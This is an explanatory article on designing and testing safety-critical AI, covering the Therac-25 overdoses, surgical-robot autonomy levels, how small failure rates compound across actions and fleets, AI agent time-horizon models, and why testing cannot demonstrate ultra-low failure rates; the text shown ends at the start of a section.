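# Designing safety for AI systems whose rare failures could cause death

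## Safety-critical AI and why some failures remain

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems and radiotherapy machines have been treated as safety-critical for decades, and safety engineering has made some of them extremely safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would wait about 25,000 years on average for a fatal accident. Surgical robots, self-driving cars and some weapons are also safety-critical, but part of their behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed by hand. Engineers can make failures of these learned components rare, but nobody yet knows how to make them impossible, so designers also have to decide what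 should happen when one occurs.

### The Therac-25

One of the most widely cited cases of software causing deaths in a safety-critical system involved no machine learning. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, with eleven units installed in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from the overdoses, though one already had terminal cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of the American and Canadian regulators.

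The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing weakened it before it reached the patient. Earlier machines guarded against this with hardware interlocks, which are physical or electrical devices that keep a machine from running until required conditions are met. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

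Two separate bugs got past those checks. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, quickly corrected the entry and started the treatment. When an operator edited that fast, the program could leave the data-entry stage before it had acted on the correction. The console showed "beam ready". The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The radiation had overwhelmed the machine's detectors, so the console displayed an underdose, along with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the clinic was overdosed in the same way in April and died within three weeks.

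The other bug came to light in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a one-byte counter was zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button during such a pass, and a patient prescribed 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

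The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, contained the same data-entry bug but had independent protective circuits. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, each new class of students edited the Therac-20's settings in unusual ways and blew fuses, sometimes three times a week. The circuits kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident research gets, because both machines had the same software error and patients died only on the one without the protective circuits.

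AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. It gave no justification for this figure and left programming errors out of the calculation. Leveson and Turner concluded that there is always another software bug, and that manufacturers should keep the hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain.

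### Failure, hazard, harm and risk

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon closes the cystic duct with clips and then cuts it. This short tube joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, which lies close by and can look much the same. Cutting the main duct causes a severe injury. Suppose a robot performs this step, and a learned component identifies the cystic duct in the camera image.

A system fails when it does not do what safety requires, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the robot marks the main duct as the cystic duct, it has failed, even if the surgeon notices and stops it. The blown fuses in Chicago were also failures, though their effects never reached the patient. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, in this case open scissors around the wrong duct. Harm is the injury itself. Standards bodies also count damage to property and the environment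 as harm, but that matters less for machines that can kill.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. How much weight to give each harm is a value judgement. If a death is judged a hundred times as bad as a complication that heals within a week, then a fatal complication that occurs once in 100,000 operations has the same risk score as the milder complication occurring once in 1,000.

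A failure rate is a probability of failure per action (engineers also write "per demand") or per hour of operation. A rate per action suits the cut, which the robot makes once, and a rate per hour suits the arm that holds the camera steady throughout the surgery. A rate means very little without its unit, as the Yakima bug shows. The program skipped its check on one pass in 256, but it ran through the set-up routine several hundred times for each treatment, so it probably skipped the check at least once for nearly every patient. The patient could be harmed only if the operator pressed a button during that pass. The same defect can therefore be described as "one in 256", "about once per treatment" or "one or two known overdoses".

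Reliability is a narrower idea than safety. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, illustrates this with an example from Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but they also raise the pressure at which it bursts, which makes the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even if the walls stay thin. Similarly, a more accurate duct-recogniser makes the robot more reliable but doesn't determine what happens when the recogniser is wrong.

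### Why failures remain

Programmers test conventional software against a written specification of what it should do, and with considerable effort they can sometimes prove that the program matches it. Nobody can write such a specification for "recognise the cystic duct in any patient". *Safety* therefore concludes that designers should treat every learned model as an unreliable component, however good its scores. Surgeons have a rule to follow before applying clips, the "critical view of safety", which requires them to clear the tissue until they can see only two structures entering the gallbladder. But *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review by Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), notes that experts who rate images by this rule's criteria do not always agree, so a model trained on their ratings also learns from their disagreement.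 Incomplete specifications cause problems in ordinary software too. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors; they attributed most computer-related accidents to requirements that omit or mishandle some condition.

The robot will also eventually encounter something its training data did not contain, such as heavy scarring, a duct in an unusual place or a new type of camera. Pescio and colleagues report that models from a single hospital may perform worse in other hospitals and on other devices. More varied data helps, but it is hard to know how much is enough. Images have so many pixels that, compared pixel by pixel, every image is far from every other, so the region the data covers has no clear edge. It is also difficult to tell with existing methods whether a new image falls inside that region, according to the National Academies. The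 robot may therefore select the wrong duct with no warning that the case is unfamiliar.

The model can also fail on ordinary patients. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's errors on the training examples. The loss seldom reaches zero, and even a loss of zero would not guarantee a correct result for the next patient. Mathematical bounds on future error exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. The model does worst on rare cases because they hardly affect its average performance. If an unusual duct appears in one training example out of 1,000, a model that gets it wrong every time loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

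The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which they describe as excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards can require of critical subsystems. They judge that statistical learning alone cannot in practice close the gap. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts errors per image, standards of this kind usually count failures per hour, and a robot sees the same object in many frames. But even if a model were a thousand times more accurate than the benchmark figure, its error rate would be 50,000 times the target, which is too large a gap for the difference in units to explain.

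Even a flawless duct-recogniser would not prevent failures caused by hardware and people. Cables stretch, lenses fog, and a tired nurse loads the wrong scan. The Therac-25 stopped constantly; on some days, a therapist at one clinic counted about 40 stoppages over the dose rate alone. The operator at Tyler had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. On the day of the first accident there, neither the video nor the audio link to the treatment room was working, so she could not see or hear the patient.

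### Levels of autonomy

How much harm a failure can do depends partly on how much the robot does alone. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a six-level scale of robot autonomy, which most of the surgical literature now uses or adapts. The right-hand column applies the scale to gallbladder surgery.

| Level | What the robot does | In gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|
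| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands, perhaps scaling the movements down | The surgeon moves every instrument from a console |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains movements while the surgeon keeps continuous control | The arm resists if the surgeon steers the scissors towards the main bile duct |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts and monitors | The surgeon marks the cystic duct and the robot clips it |
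| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies; works without close oversight once the surgeon has chosen or approved one | The robot proposes where to clip and cut, the surgeon agrees, the robot does both |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | The robot operates as a trainee surgeon would, with a senior surgeon in charge |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human | No surgeon takes part |

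The debate over weapons uses terms that describe the person's position rather than the machine's abilities. A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action, and on the loop if they supervise and can intervene. People are out of the loop when no one can intervene in time. These terms do not correspond exactly to the levels. At level 3, the surgeon approves a plan but not each cut within it. A surgeon who watches with a hand on the stop button is on the loop for a slow dissection, but out of the loop for a cut that takes a fifth of a second.

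In late 2026, surgeons still control the robots in hospitals (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Published counts of robots by autonomy level seem to conflict, largely because they define the levels differently. Pescio and colleagues place most commercial systems at level 0, while *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* puts 86 percent of the surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration at level 1 and 6 percent at level 3. The second count uses the scale from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which places a robot at level 1 even if the surgeon directs its every movement.

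Autonomous surgery is further along on bone than on soft tissue, presumably because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the cut. Some dental robots drill the jaw to a plan while the clinician supervises, which is level 2 autonomy, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*. Higher autonomy in soft tissue remains mostly experimental. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues found in July 2026 that no surgical robot has reached level 5 and that AI in these robots still serves mainly to assist clinicians. Some weapons, meanwhile, reportedly select their targets without a live link to any person.

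Three design principles address the failures that remain. Reversibility means preferring actions whose effects people can undo in the time available and without unacceptable losses. Human override means that a person can still veto, stop or take over the system's actions. Harm minimisation means choosing designs and actions that make injuries less likely and less severe, even if the system performs less well as a result.

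## How small failure rates compound

The more chances a system has to fail, the more failures reversibility, override and harm minimisation must handle. A gallbladder robot makes many critical movements in each operation, hospitals perform many operations, and a manufacturer may sell thousands of identical robots. A failure rate that looks negligible for one movement can be serious across all of them.

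### One operation

Suppose the robot fails with probability p on each critical action, and that a failure on one action doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. It completes one action safely with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot performs 100 critical actions per operation and each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure per operation is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). At 0.01% per action, the chance is about 1%.

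| Failure rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If each action independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is about n × p, as long as that chance is small. Dividing the acceptable chance of failure by n therefore gives the approximate failure rate allowed per action. If a hospital wants no more than one operation in 10,000 to include a failure, and each operation has 100 critical actions, a surgical robot can fail on only about one action in a million.

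The formula assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a robot never fails on ordinary patients but misreads the anatomy of one patient in 1,000 and fails on all 100 actions for that patient. Its average failure rate is still 0.1% per action, but it fails at least once in only 0.1% of operations, because its failures all occur in the same few operations. In general, if every action has the same failure rate p, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is between p and n × p. A hospital that knows only the 0.1% rate can therefore expect failures in anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of operations.

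Software failures are especially likely to cluster. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that engineers should not treat them like random hardware failures, because a program that fails under certain conditions will fail every time those conditions recur. One of their examples is a counter that works 65,535 times and then overflows. The program's chance of failing is zero on each of those runs and 100% on the next, so no single value of p describes it. The overflow at Yakima worked the same way, with a smaller counter.

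Ladkin and Littlewood, whose work Daniels and Tudor criticise, accept that software fails systematically. They defend the statistical approach by arguing that nobody knows when the input that triggers a failure will arrive, so failures still occur unpredictably. This defence is reasonable when the inputs are unrelated, as different patients mostly are, but it is much weaker within a single operation, where the robot sees the same duct through the same camera throughout.

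### From one robot to a fleet

If a robot fails in one operation in 10,000, and a fleet of these robots performs a million operations, the expected number of failures is 100, even if failures tend to cluster. If the failures are independent, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120.

A surgeon who performs 3,000 operations with the robot has a 74% chance of never seeing it fail, but the manufacturer should expect about 100 failures across all hospitals. If a tenth of those failures are fatal, about ten patients would die.

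Aviation sets its strictest targets for the whole fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, cite a requirement that a failure not be expected even once in the lifetime of all aircraft of a given type. Suppose a regulator applied the same standard to a surgical robot that will perform ten million operations before it is obsolete, with 100 critical actions in each, or a billion in total. A failure rate of one in a billion per action would still leave a 63% chance of at least one failure over the robot's lifetime. To reduce this to about 10%, the rate would have to be one in ten billion.

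### One fault in every machine

The expected number of failures doesn't show whether they will happen one at a time or all at once. Consider a fleet of 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. In one version, each robot fails independently, perhaps because a cable snaps. In the other, all the robots share a software fault, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something triggers it in every robot at once.

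| On a given day | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of exactly one failure | 37% | 0 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures on a day when the shared fault strikes | – | 10,000 |

A patient's risk is the same in both fleets. But with independent faults, hospitals get regular practice at dealing with a failed robot, and only a few need help on the same day. The fleet with the shared fault runs for an average of about 27 years without a failure. Then every robot fails on the same day, and there may not be enough surgeons free to take over. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for this fleet than for the other. The one advantage of a shared fault is that once engineers find it, they can remove it from every robot with a single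 correction.

A shared fault causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it in many systems at once. If all 10,000 robots use the same learned model, they may all misread the same kind of unusual duct. But patients with that duct arrive at different hospitals on different days, so the failures are spread out and look independent. Similarly, the Therac-25's data-entry bug overdosed the two patients at Tyler in different months.

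A date can be a shared trigger. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would work for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020, as would every other copy in the same time zone.

Software updates can also reach every machine at about the same time. Bloomfield and Rushby list update distribution among the risks of providing AI as a service, and cite the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. A manufacturer can limit this danger by updating 100 robots first and waiting before updating the rest. That works if the fault appears during the wait, but it wouldn't catch the leap-day bug unless the wait included 29 February. A shared cause can also defeat several safety layers within a single robot.

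### When real targets are rare

A small error rate also produces many errors when a system examines many people to find a few. Suppose a hypothetical weapon uses a classifier to identify legitimate military targets among 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are legitimate targets. The classifier correctly flags 99% of the targets (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

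| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

A classifier that is 99% accurate for both targets and non-targets will be wrong about half of the people it flags if it examines 100,000 people and only 1,000 are legitimate targets. It would flag 990 targets, but its 1% false-positive rate applies to each of the 99,000 other people, so it would flag 990 of them too. If there were only 100 targets, it would flag 99 of them along with 999 other people, and more than 90% of its flags would be wrong. With 1,000 targets, 99% of its flags would be correct only if its false-positive rate fell to about one in 10,000.

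Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, reports that face recognition helped police in South Wales catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants across 15 deployments at public events. It also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts were wrong. Dietterich notes that such a high share of false alarms is typical when an organisation wants to miss very few of the people it is looking for, because it must set the alert threshold low.

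So many false alarms may be tolerable if people can check each one before acting on it. Dietterich thinks a police force could use such a system reliably if officers checked every alert carefully. He contrasts this with face recognition in an officer's body camera, where a false alert might arrive while the officer is confronting someone believed to be armed and has no chance to check it.

Scanning everyone again may not help. If the classifier's errors on the two scans were independent, requiring both scans to flag a person would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged from 990 to about ten, while still flagging 980 of the targets. But if the classifier mistakes a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher, it may do so again on the second scan. In the worst case, all 990 people would be wrongly flagged again.

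### Catching errors in time

So far, every failure has counted as final. In practice, the surgeon or the robot may notice a misplaced clip and move it before it does any damage. If they catch and repair a fraction r of errors in time, the rate of uncorrected failures falls from p to p(1 − r) per action, and the chance of at least one in an operation becomes:

1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

For the robot with a 0.1% failure rate and 100 critical actions, the chance of at least one uncaught error falls from 9.5% to 4.9% if half of errors are caught, to 1% if 90% are caught, and to 0.1% if 99% are caught. Catching nine errors out of ten has the same effect as reducing the robot's error rate by a factor of ten. It also reduces the fleet's expected failures in a million operations from 100 to 10.

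The fraction r is a share of errors, not of actions. Suppose the robot can correct its mistakes on 90 of the 100 critical actions, and the other ten are cuts it can't undo. If half of all errors occur in those cuts, r can't exceed 50%, however well the robot corrects the rest. Repairs can also fail or introduce new errors, so only successful ones should count towards r.

Recovery slows compounding but does not stop it unless the robot corrects every error. Without recovery, the robot is more likely than not to have failed after 693 actions. If it corrects 90% of its errors, that takes about 6,900 actions.

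### A test on AI agents

AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, provide a way to test the compounding formula. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run them thousands of times on tasks of widely varying length. The tasks mostly involve programming, and a failure means only that the agent did not complete the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues measured a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

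Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. In this context, a hazard rate is the rate of failure at a given point in a task among attempts that have not yet failed (it is unrelated to the hazards of safety engineering). Ord's model gives an agent the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of actions. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is:

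P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

If an agent's chance of failing is the same in every minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it.

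Ord's model fitted well enough when he published it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this ratio within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent must succeed at all of them, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

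Later results fit Ord's constant-hazard model less well. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's model would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. One AI model's result is weak evidence, because these estimates are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 50% horizon for the successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. But Kwa and colleagues had already found that, across models, 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the constant-hazard model predicts a factor of about three.

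Agents also do better on long tasks than the model predicts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (November 2026) reported OpenAI's estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling a task's length squared the success rate, the second figure would have been 21%. In March, the estimates were 23% and 13%, while squaring 23% gives only 5%. OpenAI was estimating its own agents' performance, but the gap is large in both months.

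Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve had convinced him that the hazard rate falls as a task proceeds. The curve is:

P(success) = e^(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The estimates of k for AI agents were around 0.6, so the rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. The estimate for people was about 0.37, so their failures were even more concentrated at the start.

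One possible explanation is that agents that get through the early stages of a task have understood it and can correct later mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

But the same pattern can appear without any recovery if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each task's hazard rate stays constant over time. Across all one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Across two-hour tasks, it succeeds 41% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if all tasks had the same hazard rate, because it still completes most of the easy ones. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon rather than a third.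 This mixture reproduces both ways in which real agents depart from Ord's original model, and Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

A model's success rate can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports repeated runs of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

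*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a related explanation, which treats task length like a chess rating, as a measure of difficulty rather than of how many subtasks the agent must complete without failing. In the simplest version, the probability of success on a task of length t is T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of T₅₀. With OpenAI's figures, this formula predicts 30% success on the longer tasks in October and 13% in March, which is much closer to the estimates of 35% and 13% than the predictions from squaring.

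Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a typical success curve cannot show whether agents recover from errors or tasks merely vary in difficulty, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazard rates can produce the same curve as tasks whose hazard rates fall. Zhao therefore looked at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and an agent completed half of them, both runs would succeed 25% of the time. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the closer this figure gets to 50%.

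Using this information, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. The five most capable models in METR's original dataset seemed to have a rising rate, which would happen if early errors made later ones more likely. In METR's newer dataset, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers. The analysis also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty relative to their length, which the data cannot confirm. So a falling hazard rate is currently a weak basis for claiming that agents correct their own mistakes.

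Retrying helps less when some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But if it always fails on a third of the tasks, no number of attempts will raise its success rate above 67%. Similarly, a surgical robot that fails mainly on certain patients would gain little from trying again. It would be safer to identify those patients before surgery and have a surgeon operate on them.

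The misfit matters even more when someone calculates a very low failure rate from an agent's average performance. For an agent with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while Ord's newer curve, with k at 0.6, gives about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's newer curve, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and Ord concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure one accurately, it would need many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

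## What testing can show about rare failures

A surgical robot should fail far less often than once in 100 operations, so measuring its failure rate takes even more evidence than measuring a 99% time horizon. The most direct way to get it is to run the robot many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. Even if the robot never fails, the number of runs limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim.

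### Eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot from Johns Hopkins University that carries out the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal by itself. The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the body and had not been used in training.

Two learned models control the robot's arms. Every three seconds, the first processes recent camera images and outputs an instruction in English, either the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, or a correction, such as moving the right gripper further away. The second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Both learned from demonstrations that Hansen, Kim and colleagues have since published in *ImitateCholec* (2026). Two research assistants recorded more than 18,000 of them on 34 pig gallbladders. In some, they deliberately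 started with the instruments in the wrong place and showed how to recover.

The phase has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on each of two tubes, cuts each tube, and returns to a starting position after every clip and cut. People loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

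The robot made mistakes. In one video on the team's *SRT-H* project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the first model redirects it to one. That model predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time, but the right correction only 70% of the time. It makes about 100 predictions in five minutes of surgery. If errors were independent and any wrong prediction ruined the operation, the robot would get through five minutes only about 5% of the time. It succeeded in all eight attempts, so most of its errors must have been harmless or corrected in time.

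How low a failure rate do eight successes support? The compounding formula gives the chance of n clean operations in a row as (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the failure rate per operation. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight operations, the bound is 31%. A robot that failed in almost a third of operations would pass this test one time in 20, and one that failed in 8% would pass about half the time. The true rate may be far lower than 31%, but eight operations are too few to show it.

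When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Operations without a failure | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

To support a failure rate below 0.1%, a robot needs about 3,000 operations with no failures. If it fails once, the test needs about 4,700 operations in total.

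Counting tasks instead of operations gives the hospital no extra information about how often an operation would fail. The robot completed 136 tasks in a row (17 on each of eight gallbladders), which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. Over the 17 tasks in an operation, that compounds to 31%, the same bound as counting the eight operations directly. The average per task also mixes cuts with harmless movements back to the starting position. The robot made only 16 cuts, so its failure rate per cut could be as high as 17%. Similarly, an experiment on kidney tumours with 77 autonomous cuts and no failures still allows a rate of up to 3.8% per cut.

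Results from live animals are even scarcer. A learned system removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026). With one failure in four attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 75%. Researchers can't simply pool such trials to get a larger sample. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of studies up to March 2026, found that the robots, tasks and measures of success varied too much to combine the results statistically.

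Testing can show that a system meets a moderate target, though. If surgeons made a certain serious error in one operation in 200, about 600 operations without that error could show that a robot does no worse. The trial would be expensive, but hospitals could run it.

### Rates too low to test

To show with 95% confidence that a critical system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running day and night would take 34 years.

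Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights was ten times stricter. A system that just meets it runs for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

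Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the testing. Engineers normally fix each bug they find, so the program should improve during testing. A "reliability growth model" uses this past improvement to predict the current failure rate. In one experiment, fixing five bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. Butler and Finelli drew a line through the data and extended it to their target. By this estimate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and at ten inputs a second, finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimate assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the measured data.

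They also considered running several versions of a program and choosing the output by vote. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates to get a very low joint failure rate without a long test. But the engineers have to show that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

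Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion. They used data from a military-style command and control system to show that debugging brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each remaining bug is harder to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

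### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also found that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

The reason is that many failure rates fit the record. A program that fails once in 100 hours on average would almost certainly have failed during the test, so testers can rule it out. A program that fails once in 1,000 hours had a 37% chance of surviving, so it remains a serious possibility, and it would probably fail in the next 1,000 hours. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, averaging over all the rates that remain gives a simple formula. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

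P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has about a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours and about a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. Testers would need to observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds that the program will survive another billion.

Testers usually know something about a program besides its test results. If they have good reason to expect it to be reliable, they can claim more after the same test. But Littlewood and Strigini found that a short test adds very little to such an expectation. Testers can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has even odds of lasting a million hours only if they more or less believed it beforehand.

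A company's track record is one source of prior belief. If a development method has met its reliability target on all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will meet the target again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92%, leaving an 8% chance of missing the target, which is a lot if the target is one failure in a billion hours. Few companies have documented even ten such successes.

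Mathematical proof, another source of evidence, can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. A system that recognises ducts has no such description.

For decades, the industry has required more reliability than testing can demonstrate. Daniels and Tudor point out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that under the aviation software rules of the early 1990s, regulators demanded a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove it, certified aircraft by some other, insufficient method.

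Littlewood and Strigini thought their 1993 argument still held, though reliability requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and a newer British design needed 10⁻⁹. Some engineers had drawn the opposite lesson from their paper and defended the existing rules, on the grounds that nobody could do better. Others wanted to stop using probabilities for software altogether. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both positions, because choosing between two certification methods still means judging which one leaves fewer accidents. Other authors had also credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they denied having set one, since how much testing can show depends on the system and the budget.

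### When the tests miss the failures

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Neither assumption is safe for a surgical robot.

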